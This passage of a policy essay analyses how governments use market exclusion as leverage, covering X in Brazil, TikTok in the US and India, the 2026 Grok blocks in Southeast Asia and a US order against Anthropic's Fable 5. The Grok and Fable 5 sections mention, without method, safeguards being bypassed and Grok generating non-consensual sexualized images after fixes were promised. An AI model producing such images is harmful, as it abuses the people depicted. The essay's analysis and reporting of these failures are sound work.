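The simplest explanation for X's reversal is that it was losing users and advertising. MediaPost's *X Forced To Pay $5M In Fines To Resume Service In Brazil* attributes the decision to three weeks of such losses. People who kept using X through VPNs probably did little to offset these losses, because they appeared to be in other countries and were hard to reach with Brazilian advertising. But Brazil was only X's sixth-largest market, according to DW's *After Brazil's X ban, what social media alternatives exist?*. It accounted for about 4% of the 600 million monthly users that Musk claimed, and probably a smaller share of revenue, since advertisers usually pay less to reach people in poorer countries.

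Bluesky's growth made delay riskier for X. People use a social network because others are on it, so each prominent journalist or politician who moved gave followers a reason to move too. X could expect most users to return after a week's suspension, but could be less sure after six months. AI companies face a weaker version of this risk, because chatbot users don't need their friends to switch with them and can switch back just as easily.

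Pressure on Starlink is the third explanation, and Human Rights Watch notes that Brazilian media favored it. Starlink had more than 250,000 customers in Brazil, according to Platformer's *X gets banned in Brazil*, and its right to operate satellites there ran only until March 2027. Moraes turned to Starlink after finding that the money he had frozen at X's own companies would not cover the fines. X was closing its Brazilian business, so further penalties would have been hard to collect without an affiliate that still had money and customers in the country.

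The timing only partly fits this explanation. Moraes had released Starlink's accounts by 13 September, about a week before X complied, so the freeze itself cannot have been what finally made X comply. The new daily fine is a more likely cause. X gave in two days after the court imposed it, and Starlink was presumably still liable if X did not pay. A month of defiance at R$5 million a day would have cost about $27 million, more than five times what X eventually paid. But X's lawyers may already have been preparing to comply, so the timing does not prove that the fine caused the reversal.

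Most governments could not copy this method against a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which has no sister company running licensed infrastructure in their countries. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are more exposed, because a court could threaten their advertising or cloud businesses in a dispute over an AI model. The method also raises a problem of fairness even where it is legal, because SpaceX and X had different shareholders, and SpaceX's other investors had no part in X's decision to disobey.

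### Reaction in Brazil and retaliation by the United States

The ban divided Brazilians along existing political lines. At a rally in São Paulo on 7 September, Bolsonaro's supporters held up a sign thanking Musk (Fortune, 2024). Three days later, opposition senators held a hearing on the economic effects of the ban and the Starlink freeze (Senado Federal, 2024). President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had no say in the court's orders, so critics could not end the ban by putting pressure on the government.

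Some of the sharpest legal criticism was about the penalties for users. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota publica sobre decisao do STF sobre VPNs* (2024) called the suspension proportionate, given how often X had ignored the court, but objected to the fine for VPN use. According to Laboissière (2024), Brazil's bar association said it would ask the court to review the fine, arguing that no one should be punished without a chance to defend themselves. Human Rights Watch questioned the ban itself, because Moraes's published reasoning did not discuss the rights of millions of people who had done nothing wrong. The ban also covered the five weeks before municipal elections on 6 October.

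The United States retaliated the following year, after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. On 30 July 2025 Trump ordered an extra 40% tariff on many Brazilian goods, raising the total to 50%, but exempted important exports such as aircraft and orange juice. The order cited Brazilian judges' treatment of American platforms, including fines, suspensions and the freezing of a company's assets. The same day, the US Treasury sanctioned Moraes under the Global Magnitsky Act, a law aimed at foreign officials accused of corruption or human rights abuses.

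The suspension of X was only one of Trump's grievances. He had also demanded an end to Bolsonaro's trial for plotting a coup, and might have imposed the tariff without any dispute over social media. Brazil continued the trial, and its Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro in September 2025. Trump exempted coffee, beef and other foods from the extra tariff in November, and the US Treasury lifted its sanctions on Moraes in December. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used to impose the tariff did not authorize tariffs.

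That ruling did not affect a separate US trade investigation, opened in July 2025 under another law, which covers Brazil's treatment of digital platforms. Pressure also continued in Congress, where in April 2026 the House Judiciary Committee's staff published *The Attack on Free Speech Abroad* (2026), their third report on Brazilian orders to American social media companies.

This retaliation came much later, so it probably had no effect on how the court handled X in 2024. It matters more for governments that consider excluding an American company in the future, including the European authorities whose digital rules Washington has also attacked. Brazil's exporters bore the cost of the tariffs, but the judge who ordered the ban did not answer to them or to voters. A minister who expects to answer to both may be slower to carry out the same threat.

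### Nigeria's longer ban

Nigeria blocked Twitter for much longer, from June 2021 to January 2022. President Muhammadu Buhari imposed the ban in retaliation after Twitter enforced its rules by deleting posts of his for inciting violence. Mekacher and colleagues report that Nigerians soon got around the block with VPNs and that few people outside Buhari's circle of supporters backed it.

Buhari and other officials moved to Koo and many citizens followed, but half of the Nigerian users were inactive within 23 days of joining. Koo's monthly users in Nigeria later fell by more than 90%. Buhari lifted the ban after a settlement with Twitter. According to the government, the company agreed to register in Nigeria, appoint a representative and pay local taxes. Brazil got X to appoint a representative, block the accounts and pay the fines in less than six weeks. Its court had made specific demands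 and could reach an affiliate's bank accounts, and people had a rival network they wanted to use.

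## TikTok in the United States and India

India blocked TikTok, the short-video app of the Chinese company ByteDance, on 29 June 2020, and the app has not returned. In 2024 the US Congress passed a law to exclude TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline, but two presidents declined to enforce it. Apart from one brief shutdown, Americans kept using TikTok for another year, until ByteDance gave up most of its stake in the American service.

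### The 2024 law

The United States first tried to exclude TikTok in August 2020, when President Donald Trump signed one order prohibiting transactions with ByteDance and another requiring it to sell TikTok's American assets. Federal courts blocked the prohibitions before they took effect, finding that they exceeded Trump's authority under the emergency law he had used, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). ByteDance spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating with officials over safeguards that would have let it keep the app, but the officials decided that its offer did not reduce the security risk enough.

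Congress supplied the missing power with the *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*. An early version gave ByteDance 180 days to sell TikTok, according to *House Report 118-417*. The final law allowed 270 days, which ran out on 19 January 2025. After that date, the law barred companies from offering or updating TikTok through American app stores or hosting it on servers in the United States.

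Any of these intermediaries that broke the law risked a fine of up to $5,000 for every American who used the app as a result. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the maximum was about $850 billion, a serious threat even to Apple or Google. (Legislators could write similar penalties for sites that host downloadable AI models.) The law did not order internet providers to block TikTok, and it ruled out action against individual users, whereas Brazil had threatened to fine anyone who reached X through a VPN.

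ByteDance could avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture", a sale that met two conditions. Owners from a foreign adversary such as China had to hold less than 20% of the business and have no other means of control. The American business also had to end any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data. The president would decide whether a sale qualified. He could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that the parties had made significant progress and signed binding agreements.

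The president can designate other apps under the same law, but only if they have more than a million monthly users and let people see what others post. A chatbot that answers each user privately would probably not qualify.

### The ruling and the shutdown

TikTok and a group of its users argued that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Supreme Court rejected their challenge on 17 January 2025, a week after hearing it. The justices applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. They held that keeping China from collecting the personal data of 170 million people was an important interest.

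The government had also argued that China could secretly manipulate what Americans saw. The court did not rule on that argument because it concluded that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. The court called the law a "conditional ban" because TikTok could stay if it was sold. But the government did not dispute TikTok's claim that a sale within 270 days was commercially infeasible, so in practice the deadline threatened a shutdown.

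Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but doubted that the law would work, because China might replace one lost surveillance app with another. In the days before the deadline, hundreds of thousands of Americans were already signing up for Xiaohongshu, another Chinese social network, even though the law was meant to limit Chinese access to data.

President Joe Biden said he would not enforce the deadline, which fell the day before he left office (Fitzhenry, 2025, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*). TikTok still went offline on the night of 18 January. It returned in less than a day, after Trump promised an order delaying enforcement. According to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025), it was back before many users noticed it was gone.

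Apple and Google were more cautious and kept TikTok out of their American stores until 13 February. Their caution was reasonable because a president's promise does not repeal a law. The federal government usually has five years to seek a civil penalty, so a president who takes office in January 2029 could try to punish conduct from 2025. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of an $850 billion fine is an expected loss of $850 million. The penalties were large enough to make the app stores act even though neither the outgoing president nor the incoming one wanted them to.

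### Five orders not to enforce the law

Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the law, and repeated the instruction four times. He did not use the 90-day extension, which would have required him to certify progress toward a sale. The last of the five orders, the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, lists the earlier four.

| Date of order | Enforcement delayed until |
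|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

The first order, published as the Federal Register's *Application of Protecting Americans From Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok* (2025), also told the attorney general to inform each provider in writing that it had not broken the law and would face no liability. States and private parties could not enforce the law themselves, because Congress had given enforcement to the attorney general. One division of the Justice Department handles enforcement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Foreign Adversary Apps*. The president could therefore stop all enforcement with a single instruction.

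In the orders, Trump said he wanted time to review the intelligence and negotiate, and to save an app that 170 million Americans used. By September he was also citing the creators who earned a living on TikTok and the businesses that advertised there. He had a political motive too, having credited TikTok with helping him win young voters in 2024. On the government's side of the model, the loss to users and the political harm outweighed the gains he expected in safety or in a reputation for firmness.

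### Who owns and controls the American service

ByteDance signed an agreement in December 2025 to move TikTok's American service into a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The deal closed on 22 January 2026, one day before the last delay ran out, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026).

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| Oracle, an American software and cloud company | 15% |
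| Silver Lake, an American private equity firm | 15% |
| MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi | 15% |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | About 30% |
| Smaller new investors | About 5% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |

The smaller investors include the family office of computer maker Michael Dell, according to Chain Store Age. SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026) reports that a seven-member board oversees the venture.

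Under the terms in Trump's September order, the venture controls the algorithm, the code and decisions about which posts to remove. An American company must store sensitive user data in its cloud. "Trusted security partners" monitor software updates and data flows, and any recommendation model that uses American data must be retrained under their supervision. ByteDance kept much of the commercial side, including advertising and online shopping.

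The deal passes the ownership test by a tenth of a percentage point. It is much less clear that it passes the second test, because the recommendation algorithm came from ByteDance, and retraining it on American data does not by itself end cooperation between the two companies. But Congress had left the president to decide whether a deal qualified, and Trump declared this one a qualified divestiture in September, nearly three months before ByteDance signed it.

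Fortune (2026) points out that the venture largely follows "Project Texas", a plan ByteDance was promoting in 2023. Under that plan, ByteDance had offered to store American data in the United States, set up an independent board and let officials inspect its code, with Oracle as its partner. The main difference is the change of owners. Officials had found ByteDance's proposed safeguards inadequate before Congress acted, so most of the added protection has to come from that change.

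Mike Masnick, a longtime critic of the law, argues in Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) that the outcome shows that the whole campaign against TikTok was a "moral panic". ByteDance still has a stake, people use the same app, and investors whom Masnick calls Trump's friends now control it. His conclusion goes too far, because the president could have accepted a weak settlement even if the danger was real. But Masnick's narrower complaint is stronger. Government lawyers have decided that a separate ban on TikTok on federal devices no longer applies, even though that ban covers apps from any entity that ByteDance owns.

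Some members of Congress are not satisfied either. A House committee planned to question the American company's chief security officer on 15 September 2026 about Chinese involvement (Rozen, 2026, *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House*). TikTok pulled out of an earlier session and is now due at a public roundtable on 15 December (Kommersant, 2026, *The Information*). The president has judged that the law's formal conditions are met, but outsiders still cannot tell whether China has lost its influence over the app.

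### India's immediate ban

On 29 June 2020, India's technology ministry blocked 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, the messaging service WeChat and the web browser UC Browser. The ministry accused the apps of secretly sending users' data to servers abroad. The ban came within weeks of a border clash with China that killed 20 Indian soldiers (Reuters, *India bans 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok*, 2020).

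According to the Press Information Bureau's *Government of India Bans 59 mobile apps* (2020), the government cited the "emergent nature of threats" and used an existing law, section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which allows it to block online services to protect national security or public order. Linklaters, a law firm, describes the measure as an interim order that the government announced by press release. The companies could argue their case only afterward.

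India's ban covered access through phones and by other means, according to AZB & Partners' *Applications Blocked on Security Apprehensions* (2020), so it included TikTok's website. Apple and Google removed the app from their Indian stores by the next day. Internet providers blocked the service, and copies already on phones soon stopped working. Removing the app from stores would not by itself have cut off existing users. In January 2021, after reviewing the companies' written answers, the government made the ban permanent.

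India banned TikTok even though it had one of the app's largest audiences. Analysts estimated that up to a third of TikTok's users worldwide were in India, according to SBS's *India bans nearly 60 Chinese apps, including TikTok and WeChat*, and a common estimate was 200 million people. That is more than the 170 million American users whose access Trump wanted to save. A large user base therefore does not always stop a government from banning an app. After the deaths at the border, many Indians wanted their government to punish China, which made the ban politically attractive even though users lost the app.

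India's ban was hardly a threat, because the government had not first set conditions that TikTok could meet to avoid it. ByteDance could not settle the border dispute between India and China. It lost the market without making any concession that would have restored access.

### Who gained from the bans

American companies quickly offered Indians alternatives to TikTok. Instagram launched its short-video feature, Reels, in India within two weeks of the ban, and YouTube chose India for the first trial of its own version, Shorts, that September. Indian apps such as Moj and Josh also competed for TikTok's audience. Instagram and YouTube probably had the advantage because millions of Indians already had their apps installed.

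India's neighbor Nepal banned TikTok from late 2023 until August 2024, which offers some evidence of how people adapt. *Regulating Social Media* (2025), a survey with about 100 respondents, found that many considered Instagram and Facebook close replacements because both offered Reels. Creators seem to have had more trouble. One respondent wrote that small creators had "been lost from the digital world". Viewers can find similar videos elsewhere in minutes, but a creator who changes platforms has to build a new following. The survey is too small to show how often this happened, and people in India's far larger market may have responded differently.

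Substitution also helps a government keep a ban in place. As viewers settle on other apps, fewer demand the old one back, and the rivals that gained from the ban have a reason to defend it. The American delays instead let people keep using TikTok and businesses keep advertising there, so excluding it was about as disruptive at the fifth deadline as at the first.

### Legal power and the will to use it

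In 2020 Trump wanted to exclude TikTok but lacked the legal power, and when he had that power in 2025, he no longer wanted to use it. A company estimating p, the chance that a government carries out its threat, therefore needs to consider both the statute and the official who enforces it. In Brazil, the judge who ordered X's suspension also supervised it. In the United States, Congress made the threat and the courts upheld it, but the president decided whether to carry it out.

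The American threat still worked, at least partly. Before the law, ByteDance had offered nearly everything except ownership. Afterward it gave up about 80% of the American venture, which Vice President JD Vance valued at about $14 billion, a low price by many estimates. The ban remained law throughout, and ByteDance could not be sure that Trump would keep renewing the delays or that the next president would honor them.

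The model of the threat helps explain why a doubtful ban could still produce such a large concession. The law set no end date for exclusion. If ByteDance expected a ban to last 20 years but saw only a 10% chance that the government would impose it, its expected loss would equal two years of American profit, ignoring leakage and the lower value of distant earnings. Few AI companies would risk two years of profit from a major market to avoid installing a filter.

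The president's discretion also affected what the threat achieved. Trump could decide when to enforce the law and what counted as compliance, and he had publicly promised to save the app. A negotiator in that position has reason to accept a weak deal and call it a strong one. The same could happen with AI if a minister who wants a popular model back online also certifies that it is safe.

The comparison with AI safety rules has limits, mainly because a company loses far more by changing owners than by adopting a safety measure. A developer that adds a filter or delays a feature keeps its business and most of its profit. ByteDance also could not comply alone, because China had restricted exports of recommendation algorithms in 2020 and could block a sale. In April 2025 Trump blamed his own tariffs for China's refusal to approve a deal that he said was nearly complete. A dispute over a safety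 measure that a company can adopt by itself should take less time to settle. Compliance may be harder to verify, though, because a regulator has to keep testing a model to know whether a safeguard still works, while anyone can check ownership by reading a list of shareholders.

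## The blocking of Grok in Southeast Asia in 2026

In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualized images of real people, including children. All three governments restored access within about three weeks, after Musk's companies promised better safeguards. This is the closest case to governments using market exclusion to enforce an AI safety rule, because xAI was based elsewhere and they wanted it to change what its model would produce. The blocks clearly led to the promises, but the company was also under pressure in larger markets, which may have had more to do with the changes to Grok itself.

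### The images and the first restriction

Grok is free to use on X and also has its own website and app. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that xAI added an image generator in 2025 with a "spicy mode" for adult content. *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (OPB, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which the state of Virginia says Grok's image generation and editing tools became available to all users in December 2025. Users could then turn a photograph of a real person into a realistic fake. According to the lawsuit, sexualized images, mostly of women, "flooded" X, and researchers warned that some appeared to show children.

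Official counts capture only part of the problem and do not estimate how many images Grok produced. X blocked around 3,500 pieces of content after India's government complained, according to LexisNexis' *X ‘accepts its mistake’, assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026). Malaysia's regulator had recorded 17 reports or complaints by 22 January, according to The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026). The Indian figure covers only what X removed, and the Malaysian one depends on people noticing and reporting images.

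xAI's first response came before any country had blocked the service. On Thursday 8 January it limited image generation and editing to paying users, as Nangoy (2026), in *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*, reported. A fee puts off casual users and leaves a payment record, but anyone willing to pay could carry on.

### Three blocks

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said she wanted to protect women, children and the public from fake pornography, and asked X to explain the harm Grok was causing, according to Bernama's *Indonesia Temporarily Blocks Access To Grok Over AI-Generated Deepfake Concerns* (2026). The ministry already had the power to act. Perpustakaan DPR, the library of Indonesia's parliament, cites a 2020 regulation that makes private online services responsible for keeping prohibited material off their systems.

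The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, judged the response inadequate, and told internet providers to restrict Grok's website and mobile app from 11 January. The regulator said the restriction would last until effective safeguards were in place, particularly for images of women and children, according to Bernama (2026). The companies therefore had a clear way to regain access, although MCMC would decide what counted as effective.

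The Philippines followed on 16 January. Its technology ministry says the ban ended on 21 January, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026), but announced this only two days later, according to MEXC's *DICT lifts Grok ban after ‘corrective actions’ taken on explicit deepfake generation* (2026).

Press reports also disagree about when Indonesia lifted its block. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported on 26 January that all three countries had restored access. Hafid said the same day that Grok was still blocked while her ministry waited for proof of compliance, according to Bernama's *Indonesia Maintains Block On AI Chatbot Grok Pending Compliance* (2026). On 31 January, the ministry announced that it was restoring access conditionally, according to Marketech APAC's *Indonesia restores conditional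 access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (2026). Some trackers date the return to 1 February, when the news spread more widely.

| Country | Block began | Block ended | Length | Basis for restoring access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 31 January or 1 February | About three weeks | A written commitment from X, with testing to follow |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | 12 days | X's confirmation that it had added the required safeguards |
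| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | 5 days | xAI's commitments and a check by government agencies |

### Why the blocks left a gap

The three governments blocked Grok but not X, which also had Grok built in. An internet provider usually blocks a service by refusing to look up its web address or by dropping traffic to its servers. This works, up to a point, on a separate website such as Grok's. Inside X, however, requests to Grok travel through the same encrypted connections as the rest of X's traffic, so the provider can see that a customer is using X but not whether the customer is asking Grok to alter a photograph.

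According to ContentAsia, MCMC described its target as the Grok application "on the X platform", but internet providers could not block Grok separately from the rest of X. Only X could do that for Malaysians. Without X's cooperation, the government would have had to block all of X, as Brazil did in 2024.

Even the separate service was probably easy to reach. A VPN gets around both kinds of block. If an internet provider only refuses to look up the address, a user can also switch to another lookup service in a device's settings. How many people got around the blocks is unknown. X itself was the more serious gap, because people were both making and publishing the images there.

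The blocks therefore probably did little direct harm to Musk's companies, which lost some use of a secondary app for five days to three weeks and kept X's advertising business in all three countries. The companies may have worried more that a government would block X next than about the blocks already in force.

### What X and xAI promised

The Philippines received what sounds like the largest concession. Its cybercrime agency said that xAI, Grok's developer, had told it the platform would "no longer use any content manipulation", according to Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). Taken literally, this would have ended all image editing, including harmless uses. But in October, xAI was still defending an image tool with filters, so the promise was either narrower than it sounded, limited to the Philippines or short-lived. An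 official said the agency had checked xAI's safeguards and was satisfied. Philippine agencies also planned to monitor the company's "self-policing", according to Daily Tribune's *Grok AI back online in PHL after safety fixes* (2026).

Malaysia sent the companies further guidance on 16 January, asking for comprehensive content moderation and security mechanisms. X's representatives met the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, on 21 January and told him that the measures were in place. The next day Fahmi assured Parliament that users could no longer generate sexually explicit or obscene images with Grok. MCMC was more cautious when it lifted the restriction on 23 January. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that MCMC cited X's explanations and "initial confirmation", and said it would keep monitoring.

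Indonesia kept Grok blocked the longest and let it back online after X sent a letter promising to improve the service and obey Indonesian law. X also said it had already restricted some features. The official in charge, Alexander Sabar, called the letter the basis for an evaluation and said the ministry would test X's claims itself. If it found further violations, it would consider suspending Grok again, according to Republic World's *Indonesia Lets Elon Musk’s Grok Back Online Under Tight Supervision* (2026).

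The threat of a second block gave X a reason to keep its word, but officials described the safeguards only in general terms. A firmer condition would have set a standard that anyone could check, such as a maximum share of test requests that could get past the filter. Without one, X and the ministry could disagree about whether a few failures were a breach.

### What made X tighten Grok

Several governments were pressing Musk's companies in the same few weeks. The order of events rules out some explanations for the company's changes:

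- 3 January: Malaysia sends its first notice.
- 5 January: Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacts X.
- 8 January: Malaysia sends its second notice, and xAI limits the image tools to paying users.
- 10 January: Indonesia blocks Grok.
- 11 January: Malaysia blocks Grok, and Indian officials say X has admitted its mistake and will obey Indian law.
- 12 January: Ofcom opens a formal investigation of X, and the British government says it will criminalize apps that create nude images of people without their consent.
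- 15 January: Ofcom notes that X says it has stopped the Grok account on its network from creating intimate images of people.
- 16 January: The Philippines blocks Grok.
- 21 to 23 January: The Philippines and Malaysia restore access.
- 26 January: The European Commission opens an investigation.
- 31 January: Indonesia announces Grok's conditional return.

The limit to paying users came before any block began, so warnings from regulators, bad publicity or both must explain it. The more important change, the new restriction on the Grok account, came only a few days after the first two blocks. It also came after Ofcom (2026) announced the British investigation on 12 January. Judging by the timing, either the blocks or the investigation could have prompted it.

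The Philippines blocked Grok after X had announced that change, so the block probably did little more than give officials a closer look at the safeguards. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the EU is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network. That investigation began even later, so it cannot explain the January restrictions unless X was trying to prevent it.

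Britain had the strongest means of pressure. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall told Parliament that X could face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and a court order blocking the whole site. Suppose, using invented figures, that the Grok app earned $20 million a year in the three Southeast Asian countries that blocked it and X's worldwide revenue was $2.5 billion. Losing all three countries for three weeks would cost about $1.2 million. Even a 1% chance of the maximum British fine would be an expected loss of $2.5 million, about twice as much, without counting a British block.

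India obtained a promise from X without blocking Grok. Its technology ministry had rejected X's first reply as inadequate, and X made the promise on the weekend of the first blocks, according to unnamed officials. India had previously banned TikTok, so X had reason to take India's warnings seriously. India may be a better example of a successful threat than any of the three countries that blocked Grok.

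The blocks are the most likely cause of the formal commitments. X's representatives met Malaysia's minister and wrote to Indonesia's ministry because access to Grok depended on it. The Southeast Asian governments probably also added to the pressure in larger markets by showing regulators there that a block was politically possible.

Musk's public statements were a poor guide to what his companies would do. He called the British government "fascist" and accused it of trying to stifle free speech, and reporters who contacted xAI's press address got the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies", but the companies were tightening restrictions on Grok that same week. In Brazil, X had also defied a court before meeting its demands. A government that took Musk's insults as a refusal to comply might therefore have given up too early.

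### Ofcom's investigation

Britain's threat was less immediate than ministers made it sound. A court can order internet providers to block a site, or order advertisers and payment companies to stop serving it, but only where this is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm. In February, Ofcom (2026) said that it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely, given their effect on free expression, and that the law set a "high bar" for blocking. Ministers also had to consider the risk of American retaliation, after the US tariffs on Brazil the year before.

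The Southeast Asian regulators could block the separate Grok service but could not remove Grok from X. Ofcom could investigate X but not the making of illegal images on the separate service, because the Online Safety Act mainly covers services on which users share material with one another, search services and pornography. An image that a chatbot makes privately for one person usually falls outside the Act. If the image is pornographic, the Act applies, but its main requirement is an age check.

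The investigation has moved slowly. In February, Ofcom announced an audit in which its researchers would examine Grok on X using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Ofcom's evidence showed that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography on X. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom made no finding on X's duties to children, and on 14 October it narrowed the case to illegal content and how X handles complaints about it.

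Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom was still gathering evidence on whether X had broken the law. It had not issued a provisional decision, which has to come before a fine. Indonesia took days to block Grok and three weeks to get a written commitment. Ofcom's process gives the company far more chance to defend itself, but few companies would fear a block that might be years away. The fix for the age checks suggests that X still responds to British pressure when the change is easy to make.

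### Whether the safeguards held

In June, *WIRED* found that Grok's platform was still hosting explicit fake images of prominent women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). xAI removed the links the magazine found. Hosting these images is a different failure from generating them, since some could have dated from before the January changes. But xAI had promised to crack down on this material, and its staff could have looked for it themselves instead of leaving that to journalists.

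Reuters tested Grok and found that it still produced sexualized images of people on request, even when the user said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The newspaper doesn't date the tests, so it is unclear how soon after the January promises the filter failed, or whether xAI has fixed it since. Either way, Fahmi's assurance to Parliament was too strong.

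xAI blames users who get around its protections, and has begun suing some of them. Those suits are consistent with real safeguards that determined people can defeat. They also move part of the responsibility from the company to its customers, which is not what the three governments had asked for.

On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon, both Democrats, sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards to attract users to Grok, and calls the weakness "not a failure but a feature". Virginia had warned the companies in October that it might sue, and both states are seeking money and court orders (Free Press Journal, *Virginia & Oregon Sue Elon Musk's Companies*, 2026). The companies reply that they acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool (Rankin, *States sue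 Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, 2026).

No court has yet ruled on these allegations. They mostly concern how the companies designed and launched the tool, so they are less useful for judging how well Grok's filters worked by November. But they suggest that the January promises did not satisfy other governments.

The defendants include SpaceX, which now has an AI subsidiary, so Grok and Starlink have much closer corporate ties than before. A government in a future dispute over Grok may therefore find it easier than Brazil's court did to justify acting against Starlink. That could make its threats more credible in countries where the Grok app earns little.

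### Minnesota's law and xAI's lawsuit

xAI responded very differently to Minnesota, which passed the first American ban on "nudification" tools. The law took effect on 1 August 2026. It forbids website operators, software developers and others to let users make realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photograph, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Companies risk civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages. The state Senate passed the bill unanimously and only one member of the House did not support it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

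The law works as a conditional ban on one feature and does not exclude Grok from Minnesota. An image tool can stay if it reliably refuses these requests. A developer that cannot make its filter reliable enough would have to remove the feature there or risk penalties.

xAI sued three days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. On 4 September District Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it. He found that xAI had waited too long to ask for emergency relief and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. He also wrote that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. On 2 October the federal appeals court for the region put the law on hold while xAI appeals. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so it says little about whether the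 law is constitutional.

xAI says Grok already has "rigorous protections" against nudified and sexualized images of real people. Even if that is true, the company probably fought Minnesota's law because of the liability it creates. Each image that gets past the filter could bring a penalty or a private lawsuit. When a company has only made a promise to a ministry, it can say it has done its best, and the ministry decides whether a failure is serious enough to act on. xAI also had a reason to fight the first such law because other states might copy it if it survived a challenge.

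xAI could also fight without losing anything in the meantime. Grok did not have to leave Minnesota while the courts considered the case, and the appeals court suspended the law after two months. Malaysia and Indonesia kept Grok blocked until the company had satisfied them about its safeguards, so every further week of argument was another week offline. A few assurances were a much cheaper way out than a lawsuit there, even for a company that was willing to go to court at home.

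## The US order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the newest models from the San Francisco developer Anthropic. The company could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department cleared Mythos 5 for some American organizations on 26 June. It lifted the whole order on 30 June, after Anthropic had tightened Fable 5's safeguards and promised closer cooperation, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Most of the earlier cases involved a government shutting a foreign company out of its own market, whereas here the developer's home government closed every market at once, so users could not regain access through a VPN.

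### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only trusted partners in a cyber-defense program called Project Glasswing could use it. Fable 5, the public version, relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for dangerous requests. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

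A week earlier, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. The scheme was voluntary and did not authorize mandatory licensing, according to the order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials several times that Fable 5 was coming and that they did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

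On Thursday evening, 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted the administration. The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. Officials say they spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In this version, a call at 1 p.m. gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat.

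The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost Fable 5.

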